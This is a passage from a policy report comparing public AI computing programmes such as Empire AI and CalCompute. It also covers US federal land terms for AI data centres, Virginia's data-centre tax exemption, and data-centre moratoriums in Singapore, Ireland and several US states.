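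Neither bill would require users to test the models they build. The Senate bill would encourage them to publish the software they develop. This would create the same tension as Bristol's publication duty, and would matter just as little while awards are small.

### Empire AI

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed Empire AI in January 2024, the month the NAIRR pilot began. Empire AI is a non-profit consortium whose founding members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. The University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and Mount Sinai's medical school joined in 2025.

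The original plan for New York's Empire AI was worth more than $400 million. The state promised up to $275 million, and members and private donors, including the Simons Foundation and Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, were to provide the rest. The state added $90 million in 2025. Its first promise alone equals about nine years of nationwide NAIRR funding at the 2026 level.

The University at Buffalo hosts Empire AI's machines. The first, Alpha, began serving researchers in late 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Private money helped, and a small first system on an existing campus is much easier to set up than a national centre.

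Computing time goes to researchers at the member institutions, and universities such as Columbia choose among their own applicants. This arrangement is simple and gives each university a reason to keep paying, but a researcher at a private college outside the consortium has little chance of getting time, except through a colleague at a member institution. The state and city university systems widen access because they have dozens of campuses between them.

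Empire AI is less exposed to a bad budget year than NAIRR, because the consortium keeps any machine it has already bought. The risk comes when the chips need replacing, because a new governor or legislature would then have to find the money again. Private gifts might not be repeated either, since donors often prefer to fund new projects.

### CalCompute

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has two largely separate parts. The better-known part regulates frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish staff who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

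The other part creates a planning group for CalCompute. An earlier safety bill, SB 1047, had also included a public cluster, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53 the group has 14 members:

- four from universities and national laboratories
- four experts in technology and AI
- three from labour unions
- three from public interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates

The state's Secretary of Government Operations appoints the first eight members, and leaders of the legislature's two chambers appoint the other six. The group must propose how to create CalCompute, if possible within the University of California. The law requires a platform that is "fully owned and hosted", so a plan that only provided commercial cloud credits would not qualify.

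The group's report is due by 1 January 2027. It must estimate the cost, suggest funding sources, and recommend how to govern the cluster and choose its users. The group dissolves once it has delivered the report, and the legislature then decides whether to build anything.

Under the section's last clause, the CalCompute part takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. Until then, no one is legally required to form the group or deliver the report, and the January deadline does not apply. The clause covers only the planning, and building the cluster would need a second, much larger sum that SB 53 does not promise. The rules for frontier developers have no such clause and took effect in January 2026.

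SB 53 covers both public compute and AI safety but barely connects them. The group must aim for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the law reserves no time for safety research. Few CalCompute users would ever fall under the rules for developers. Even Isambard-AI would need about 55 days at its full theoretical speed to reach the rules' threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and probably several months in practice. The group could still recommend guaranteed time for safety research, or tests for the largest projects, because its report must cover the terms of use.

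The federal draft that would override state laws on building AI models threatens SB 53's duties on developers much more than it threatens CalCompute. CalCompute places no duties on developers, so the override would probably not affect it.

### Three ways to lose a programme

| | NAIRR | Empire AI | CalCompute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | NSF, but each donor chooses what to give | The consortium and its members | The planning group recommends, and the legislature decides |
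| Who gets time | Researchers and educators nationwide, and some small firms | Researchers at member institutions | Nobody yet |
| Where the money comes from | Yearly federal budgets and donated time | The state, members and private gifts | No source yet |
| What could end it | An empty budget line, a decision by NSF, or donors leaving | No money for new machines, or members leaving | The legislature never pays for it |

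NAIRR is the most open of the three and the easiest to stop. Empire AI is the most secure for now, largely because it serves a small group of institutions that have paid to join. A federal programme announced in August 2026 is an attempt to combine the two approaches. NSF plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten state or regional AI hubs, with awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). NSF pays for coordination, training and courses, but the partners must find the computing themselves.

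Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that regional partners could together provide computing at a scale "no federal program could achieve alone". New York's experience partly supports this. But the largest award would be $2.4 million a year, none of it for chips, so the programme suits states that already have rich universities and willing donors. NSF says it wants to correct uneven access to AI infrastructure across the country, but the states with the least access will find it hardest to supply their own machine.

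## American public land and tax relief for private data centres

American governments give far more support to private data centres than to computing for researchers. In its 2025 fiscal year, Virginia alone gave up nearly 60 times as much in sales tax on data-centre equipment as Congress gave NAIRR for 2026. The public's return on this support depends mostly on the conditions attached to it. In January 2025 the federal government wrote detailed conditions, including one on safety, for AI data centres on its own land, but it dropped them six months later. Virginia spent much of 2026 debating whether to end its tax break or ask for more in return.

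### Biden's terms for federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. The order directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one able to train a model about as good as the best of its day. Companies would own what they built, while the government would still own the land.

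The full text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), sets out ten terms for the leases. The ones on safety, security, power and cost were these:

- The owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body. It would cover joint research and evaluations of any model that was on the site, whether companies trained it there or only ran it, to assess "national-security or other significant risks".
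- Companies had to follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These standards protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as well as the buildings and chips.
- Companies had to obtain enough new clean power for the whole centre and match its use hour by hour. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power counted, and so did gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.
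- Companies had to pay for everything, including the government's environmental reviews, new power lines, the eventual removal of the buildings, and rent at market value.

Companies also had to plan how start-ups and small firms could buy any computing time that frontier training did not need. Biden stressed this requirement and the promise not to raise families' costs in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025).

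The safety term went further than anything in Bristol's user contract or the EU's gigafactory tender but was still fairly weak. It set no test that a model had to pass and gave the government no power to stop a training run or block a release. A memorandum of understanding, like the one behind Stargate UK, is normally a promise to cooperate. The term also applied to whoever owned or ran the centre, and a company that only rents out chips can't usually hand over its customers' models. The two secretaries could leave out any of the ten terms they thought did not serve the public interest. The security terms were firmer, because the Defense Department had a year to write regulations with penalties, and the Energy Department had to impose much the same rules on its sites.

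### What Trump's order offered instead

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked Biden's order. The new order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, about 20 times what Isambard-AI draws. It also covers the power lines, power plants and chip factories that such centres depend on, if the sponsor commits at least $500 million or the project adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. Four cabinet secretaries can add other projects.

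The order offers these projects land, faster permits and possibly money. The Energy and Interior departments are to open up suitable sites, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases. Agencies are to exempt more projects from full environmental review, and federal loans and grants that cover less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger a review. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists loans, grants and tax incentives among the possible support. The order also mentions "offtake agreements", a form of advance purchase, but it specifies no amount, and any spending depends on Congress.

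| Subject | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of models | Agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on evaluations | Nothing |
| Security | Detailed standards, with regulations to follow | General references to national security |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No requirement; support for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Who pays | The company, for everything | No general rule; federal money possible |
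| Small firms | A plan to offer them spare computing time | Nothing |
| Target for full operation | End of 2027 | None |

### Four sites, no reported leases

The search for sites continued after Biden's order ended. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its properties as possible locations, and it later chose four to go first: Idaho, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked for proposals for the last three between September and November 2025, after Trump had revoked the conditions.

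| Site | Developer | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy for power | Lease unsigned in late August; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | In July, selected to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge | None | Department turned down all proposals |
| Idaho | None reported | No reported progress |

The most advanced project is at Paducah, Kentucky. The Department of Energy chose Brookfield, a New York investment firm, to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus there on the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). NextEra will build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The partners put the campus's computing capacity at more than 1.2 gigawatts, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private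 Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. That is at least eight times what the EU asks of a large gigafactory. The department expects 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

The Kentucky project is meant to bring in $100 billion of private money. A Brookfield spokesperson told WTOP News, in *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026), that 30% would go on buildings and power and the rest on equipment such as chips and servers. Brookfield was still talking to possible customers when it announced the project, so about $70 billion depends on tenants that nobody has named. That share is no firmer than the private pledges in Britain's AI Growth Zones. Kentucky's utility regulator must also approve the power contract.

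In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own power, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the choice is not a final award and the project still needs permits and "safety and security reviews". These reviews probably concern the site, which once made plutonium for bombs, rather than the AI models customers will run there.

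In early August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) presented Oak Ridge as the country's next "American Energy Hub". Three weeks later, Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* quoted a department spokesman as saying that it was turning down the data-centre proposals it had received. He said the department would concentrate on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio, but had not ruled out data centres at Oak Ridge later. Idaho seems to have no data-centre developer. It is also not among the three states the department is considering for a separate nuclear programme (Erblat and Merzbach, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*, 2026).

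Portsmouth was not one of the four sites, but its project is further along than most of theirs. In March 2026 the department announced a 10-gigawatt data centre there with a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A trade agreement with Japan includes $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power. No signed lease or start of construction appears to have been announced at any of the four original sites by early December 2026.

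One of Biden's aims has survived in a new form. The Paducah partners have promised to pay for the power plant themselves and to build surplus capacity for the regional grid. The administration calls this its Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The announcements for Paducah and Savannah River mention no safety evaluation of models and no standards for protecting model weights. The final leases could still contain security terms, particularly at Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site.

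### Did the conditions have to go?

The argument for conditions is that the government is giving companies something scarce and can ask for something in return, as any landlord would. Events at the sites support this. Paducah already has power lines, water, fibre and roads that served the uranium plant, and the partners say these speed up the work considerably. At Oak Ridge the department was able to reject every proposal. Federal land is also becoming more valuable as towns turn against data centres. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes getting past local opposition as one of the administration's aims. The two counties around Oak Ridge have both adopted two-year moratoriums.

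The administration set a condition about power at Paducah and still received a $100 billion proposal. The condition may have burdened the partners less than it seems, because a campus of that size needs its own power supply anyway.

Opponents of such conditions argue that they slow construction and drive it elsewhere. Trump's order refers to "easing Federal regulatory burdens", and *Watt's Next?* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as limiting requirements seen as obstacles to fast building. Nobody has tested this claim directly, because no developer bid for the four sites under Biden's terms. But dropping the conditions did not produce quick results. Biden's order set deadlines of June 2025 for choosing developers and the end of 2027 for centres to reach full capacity. Without the conditions, the department named its first developer at the four sites in July 2026,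 and Paducah is due for completion in 2031.

Biden's dates were probably never realistic, so this comparison only shows that the conditions were not the main obstacle. The clean-power requirement could easily have become an obstacle, though. Running a 1.8-gigawatt campus around the clock on solar power would take roughly 7 gigawatts of panels, assuming they averaged a quarter of their maximum output, plus enough batteries to last through the night. New nuclear plants take many years to build. A developer might reasonably have chosen private land and a gas plant instead.

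The safety term required model evaluations, which take staff, access and some computing time, but no turbines, permits or power lines. It seems unlikely to have delayed a campus by even a few months or added a significant cost to a $100 billion project. There is a fairly strong case for removing the clean-power term but only a weak one for removing the safety term, which the administration dropped at the same time.

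A better objection to the safety term is that it would have reached few models. Most American AI data centres are on private land, and a company that did not want government evaluators could train its models there. There is also a gap at Paducah, where Brookfield does not train AI models and would have had to write the duty into its contracts with tenants. These are reasons to expect modest results from conditions on land, but not to think the condition would have done harm.

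### Virginia's tax break

States have less land to give, but they can offer tax relief. By August 2026, 38 states had tax incentives specifically for data centres, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Do Data Centers Deliver?* (2026). Virginia's incentive is the most studied. The state has the world's largest data-centre market, with 6,426 megawatts running in mid-2025 and more than 24,000 planned, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026).

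Since 2008 Virginia has let qualifying data centres and their tenants buy computers and software without paying the 5.3% sales tax. Legislators expected this to cost up to $1.54 million a year, according to a state senator quoted in Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. It now costs over a thousand times as much:

| Fiscal year (July to June) | Cost to the state |
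| --- | --- |
| 2010–2017 | $417 million in total, or about $52 million a year |
| Up to 2023, as first estimated | $80–100 million a year |
| Up to 2023, with better reporting | $412–685 million a year |
| 2024 | About $1 billion |
| 2025 | About $1.8 billion |

The first figure comes from VACo, the association of Virginia's counties. The next two come from *Economic Development Incentives 2024* by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's auditor. Part of the jump came from better reporting, so the early costs were probably higher than reported. The 2024 figure comes from Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The 2025 figure is 5.3% of the $33.2 billion of tax-exempt purchases that companies reported for that year. It is consistent with the auditors' totals, which rose from $2.7 billion for 2021–2024 to about $4.5 billion for 2021–2025.

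### Why the cost has no ceiling

The exemption applies to whatever qualifying companies buy. To qualify, a company must invest a minimum amount and create a minimum number of jobs. There is no maximum, and the legislature doesn't vote on the total each year. India's subsidy, by contrast, goes only to users the government approves and comes out of a fixed budget.

AI makes an open-ended exemption much more expensive. At Brookfield's proportions, a campus like Paducah would hold $70 billion of equipment, and the exemption would be worth $3.7 billion if the campus were in Virginia. Companies replace the equipment every few years and would claim the exemption again each time. If developers built all 24,000 megawatts planned in Virginia and equipped them at the same cost per megawatt, the first set of machines would cost the state nearly $50 billion in lost tax. The real cost should be far lower,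 because many centres will never open and ordinary cloud servers are cheaper than AI chips, but the state has no rule that would stop the cost from growing.

The exemption is due to run until 2035. Glenn Youngkin, the governor until January 2026, wanted to extend it to 2050.

### What Virginia gets back

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) credits the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year of the state's economic output, mostly from construction. These figures cover the whole industry, including centres that would have come without a tax break. JLARC's November 2026 review puts the effect of the tax exemption at 18,130 jobs over five years, according to Heckt, in *JLARC*. Few of the jobs are permanent. Companies reported 1,610 net new jobs for 2025, or about $1.1 million of tax relief per job.

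The same review found that the state got back 22 cents in tax for every dollar companies saved. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while the state got back $179.4 million a year. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) reports that an earlier JLARC estimate was 48 cents, and that the exemption created more jobs per dollar than any other kind of incentive except grants.

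Nearly all of the drop from 48 cents to 22 seems to come from a change in one assumption. The auditors used to assume that 90–100% of data-centre activity in Virginia happened because of the exemption. After comparing tax breaks across the country, they now assume about 50%. Applying the new assumption to the old estimate gives 24 to 27 cents. Even if the exemption caused all the activity, the state would get back only about 44 cents on the dollar, so the exemption loses money for the state budget in either case.

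If half the activity would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, Virginia would never have collected half of the exempted tax, and its loss is smaller than the return of 22 cents per exempted dollar suggests. On that assumption, the state gave up about $406 million a year and got back $179 million, a net loss of roughly $230 million instead of the $632 million that the auditors' figures imply.

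The estimate also leaves out local taxes, which Broadband Breakfast puts at more than $2 billion, apparently each year. Heckt reports that Loudoun County, just outside Washington, collects $1.2 billion in property tax from data centres, 39% of its budget.

The result for the state and its counties together depends on how much of the industry the exemption attracts. On the 2025 figures, they come out ahead if it accounts for more than about 39% of the activity:

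| Share of activity that depends on the exemption | Sales tax given up | State and local taxes gained | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 39% | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | About zero |
| 50% | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion | +$0.5 billion |

This rough calculation leaves out what counties spend on services for the centres and any effect on residents' electricity bills. The gains are also uneven, since Loudoun collects much of the local tax while the whole state loses the sales tax. The auditors' 50% is not far above the break-even point, and they expect the exemption to matter less as companies worry more about finding power and communities that will accept them. The tax break may well have been worth its cost in the past, but it may not be for the next round of centres.

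### The 2026 budget fight

In February 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's tax exemption for data centres on 1 January 2027, eight years early, and spending the added revenue on transport and water. The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption but require companies to meet clean-energy standards.

Opponents of repeal made two main arguments. Electrical workers told legislators that construction jobs would move to other states with similar tax breaks, according to Mountain Media News' *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption*. A Republican senator argued that the state had made a deal with companies that had already invested, and should change the terms only for future projects. His argument is stronger for buildings than for chips. A company that built a centre on the promise of tax-free equipment until 2035 has a fair complaint, but the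 state could have ended the exemption only for new centres.

The industry's lobby group, the Data Center Coalition, pointed to more than $100 billion of investment in three years. In its earlier *JLARC Statement* on the 2024 audit, the group had said that data centres made up 84% of the capital investment that the state's development agency tracked between 2022 and 2024. Supporters of repeal replied that companies would keep coming without the exemption. The investment figures can't settle this because they don't show how much of the money would have come without it.

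The dispute held up Virginia's budget for months. On 22 June, days before a possible government shutdown, lawmakers kept the exemption and added a tax on the electricity that data centres use. The tax should raise about $600 million a year, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls it the first statewide tax in the US tied specifically to data centres' electricity use. The legislature approved the governor's budget amendments a week later, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia General Assembly approves Spanberger’s budget amendments, ending monthslong impasse* (2026).

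Virginia's compromise recovers only about a third of the $1.8 billion of relief. But if the auditors are right that half the activity depends on the exemption, the state's own net loss in 2025 was about $500 million, which the new tax would more than cover. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the new tax is capped. The exemption has no cap, so the state's loss could eventually exceed what the tax raises.

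Lawmakers also passed rules on data centres' water use, cooling and backup generators, but these apply whether or not a company claims the exemption. Many only require reports or studies, according to the National Law Review's *2026 Virginia Environmental Legislative Update for Data Centers* (2026).

In September Governor Abigail Spanberger issued Executive Order 22, under which Virginia's development agency may no longer offer fast-track permits or site preparation to new data centres of 25 megawatts or more, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Launches Data Center Accountability Framework* (2026). State agencies may no longer sign secrecy agreements that hide a project's public incentives or its demand for power and water. The tax exemption, the largest form of support, continues because it is in state law and she cannot remove it by order. The order also creates a task force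 on the risks of "unregulated AI development", but does not link its work to any incentive.

Other states are reconsidering their incentives too. Harpel (2026), a consultant who advised Oregon, lists Ohio, Arizona and Illinois as suspending them, and Pennsylvania and Utah as adding conditions. The conditions she describes cover investment, jobs, wages, water, electricity, noise and local support, but not the AI models the data centres run. If more states withdraw their tax breaks, companies will find it harder to threaten to leave Virginia. One delegate told an October meeting on the exemption, "We have leverage we never had before", according to WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026). The meeting ended without agreement, and the legislature will take up the question again in its 2027 session.

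## Stopping and restarting data-centre approvals in Singapore, Ireland and the United States

Some governments have gone further than Virginia and stopped approving data centres for a time. Singapore did so in 2019, and Ireland did much the same in 2021 without calling it a moratorium. Both have since resumed approvals on stricter terms. In the United States, the governors of New York and Texas ordered statewide pauses in 2026, while a bill in Congress would stop construction nationwide until new laws cover AI safety and workers. Nearly all the other pauses are about electricity, water and land.

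### Singapore's pause and its competitions

Singapore has little land and strict planning rules. In 2019 it stopped new data-centre projects, and the release of land for them, while it reviewed its strategy. The review ended in January 2022, according to *Singapore pilots sustainable way to grow data centre capacity* by the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that seeks foreign investors.

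In July 2022 the Singapore government opened a pilot competition instead of going back to taking applications as they came. It offered a fixed number of megawatts, and officials chose among the operators' proposals. In 2023 it awarded 80 megawatts, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. The winners included the American operator Equinix and a consortium of the operator AirTrunk and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*.

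Singapore's Green Data Centre Roadmap of 2024 included plans for another 300 megawatts of capacity through greener energy and more efficient equipment, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Upcoming Data Centers in Singapore in 2026*. A second competition opened in December 2025 with at least 200 megawatts on offer, presumably part of that total.

Both competitions capped power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers, but some goes on cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The cap was 1.3 in the pilot and 1.25 in the second round, with the computing equipment at full load.

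A data centre whose computing equipment draws 50 megawatts would draw 62.5 megawatts in total at a PUE of 1.25 (50 × 1.25), with 12.5 megawatts going to everything except computing. At a PUE of 1.3, it would draw 65 megawatts. Over a year of non-stop running, the stricter limit would save 21,900 megawatt-hours (2.5 × 8,760), a little under 4% of the site's electricity.

PUE treats all power that reaches the chips as well used, so a centre full of idle chips could meet a PUE limit. Singapore partly addresses this weakness by also requiring efficient computing equipment and steps to help customers keep it busy.

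| | Pilot (2022–23) | Second round (2025–26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity awarded | 80 MW | 200 MW |
| PUE limit | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | A plan to cut emissions, with no minimum share | At least 50% of capacity |
| Computing equipment | Best-in-class efficiency | A specific Singapore standard for efficiency |

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which runs the competitions with EDB, set out the pilot's terms in *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022). EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) gives the terms of the second round.

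The green-energy rule is much harder to meet than the other new demands. A 50-megawatt centre would need 25 megawatts of green power, half its total, day and night. The rules accept solar panels on the building, but these could supply only a small part of that, so most will probably come from fuels such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen, which are scarce and expensive.

Singapore's government received more than 20 proposals and in August 2026 provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). All four promised to exceed the minimum requirements. They will build on Jurong Island, where a state agency is developing a low-carbon site for data centres. The government can ask for so much largely because it made approvals scarce. It has not used this bargaining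 power to set conditions on AI models, since the criteria cover energy, connectivity and economic benefit.

Singapore has in effect replaced its moratorium with a quota, which keeps growth low. The two rounds total 280 megawatts over seven years, less than a quarter of the computing capacity planned for the Paducah campus in Kentucky alone. Companies with exceptional proposals can negotiate separately with EDB, so the true total may be higher. According to JD Supra, scarce land and strict rules have led global technology firms to look elsewhere, including Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Some of the electricity demand that Singapore avoided has therefore probably moved there. EDB will consider another round in 18 to 24 months, which means 2028.

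### Ireland's undeclared moratorium

Ireland's problem was the electricity grid, especially around Dublin, where most of its data centres are. A grid operator must be able to meet peak demand even if a power station or major line fails. Data centres run day and night, so a new one adds nearly its full load to the peak, and the lines into Dublin had little spare capacity. When the regulator published its proposals in early 2025, Ireland's total electricity demand had grown 24% since 2015, according to Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres*, and data centres were a key reason to expect more growth.

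In November 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* explains that the CRU thought a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but that its criteria were onerous enough to amount to one. Developers could still apply, but they had little chance of an offer and no date when that would change.

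It took four years to replace the direction. After a 19-month review and a draft in February 2025, the CRU published a new policy on 12 December 2025. A data centre that wants to draw more than 10 MVA (roughly 10 megawatts) now has to meet these main requirements, set out in DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026):

- It must provide new generation, on site or nearby, that can run on demand.
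- It must bring new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual electricity use.
- The grid operators must take its location into account, including whether the local grid is already short of capacity.

Generators at new data centres in Ireland must also supply electricity to homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

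A 50-megawatt site running non-stop uses 438,000 megawatt-hours a year, so under the Irish rule its developer would need 80% of that, or 350,400 megawatt-hours, from new renewable power. If wind farms produce 30% of their maximum output on average, that takes about 133 megawatts of turbines, in addition to the plant that can run on demand. This is a heavy requirement, but much lighter than Biden's short-lived terms for federal land, which required enough clean power for the whole centre, matched hour by hour. The Irish rule counts renewable power over a year, so a centre can run on gas on a still night.

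O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, describe the policy as a reset that replaces a "reactive, moratorium style approach" with a structured one. They are lawyers who advise on such projects, but the description is fair. Developers can now see what they must do to get a connection, even if few can afford it. Large technology companies will be able to finance a power plant more easily than small operators.

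No published study appears to have measured the pause's effect on investment or the grid. The pause kept some projects off the grid, but it is unclear how many of those projects would have been built. Demand still grew, since the pause applied only to new offers and centres with existing contracts could keep filling up. More than three years into the pause, the CRU still expected data centres to increase demand sharply. The new policy is only a year old, too recent for much new capacity to have opened under it.

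### Which American pauses took effect

Maine's legislature was the first in the US to pass a statewide moratorium, with a bill that would have stopped data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, wanted time to write rules before the industry outgrew them. Supporters argued that large centres strain the grid and raise household bills, while industry groups said the pause would deter investment and send projects to neighbouring states, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026).

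Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill pausing data centres on 24 April 2026 because it had no exemption for one planned at a former mill in the town of Jay. She still thought "a moratorium is appropriate", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on 4 June, by 44–16 and 102–39, covering state permits for centres of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62 instead, which made New York the first state with a moratorium in force. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) lists its limits:

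- It starts at 50 megawatts.
- It covers only permits that the state's environmental agency has discretion to refuse, and leaves local approvals alone.
- Applications that the agency had already judged complete go ahead.
- Centres used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing are exempt, and the order names Empire AI among the exemptions.

The law firm Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts. A 49-megawatt centre would still draw about ten times as much power as Isambard-AI. A member of Hochul's staff said the order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on the stricter bill, which technology firms strongly oppose, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul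 vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

On 3 August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and said no project could move forward until it was complete. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, was considering about 474 gigawatts of requests, more than five times the state's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90% of the new requests were for data centres. That would be some 427 gigawatts, or three and a half times what the research firm Rystad Energy expects the whole country to add between 2027 and 2030. Most of the queue is probably speculative, and an audit is a sensible way to find out which projects are real.

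In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centres. Campaigners found that some construction permits were still getting through, and the agency then shut down its automated filing system. It resumed issuing permits in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost re-election. The grid pause remains, and ERCOT is due to report its findings on 10 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, has promised a new pause from January.

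Elsewhere, most proposals have failed or are still pending. Virginia's legislature defeated a bill to pause final local approvals. Two Republican state senators in Michigan proposed a pause in June. Oregon passed a law that pauses a property tax break for new centres but does not stop construction. In New Mexico, colleagues of Representative Micaela Lara Cadena told her in July that a moratorium was "dead on arrival". KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that by December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised one for her first day in office. Lara Cadena now worries that late converts who helped bring a huge AI campus to the state will weaken the rules that follow.

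Cities have moved faster, with Oakland and San Francisco both approving data-centre moratoriums in October, Oakland's for 45 days, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*.

### How much the pauses delay

In November 2026, Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counted 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity in nine states. Rystad Energy gave a much smaller figure that month, in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), because it estimated delays rather than planned capacity. It expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay only about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the 121 gigawatts it forecasts for the country. If the pauses lasted another year, the delay would exceed 10 gigawatts, but most of that capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

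The estimates differ because Thomas counts the capacity companies have planned, while Rystad counts the capacity it expects them to build and estimates that 16% of it still needs approval. About half the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on. Rystad's estimate is the better guide to how a pause would affect the supply of computing, and it suggests that ordinary construction delays matter far more than a pause would.

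Rystad expects a larger effect from the permanent rules that utilities and states are writing. From January, Virginia will require data centres signing grid contracts to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A 500-megawatt centre could have to post $750 million, which should discourage anyone who is only reserving a place in the queue.

### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It is the only measure described here that makes the restart depend on AI safety and worker protections.

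The text of the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of any data centre used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover centres above 20 megawatts with densely packed or liquid-cooled servers. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective.
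- The economic gains benefit workers, including through policies to prevent job losses.
- New centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidy, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities affected.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

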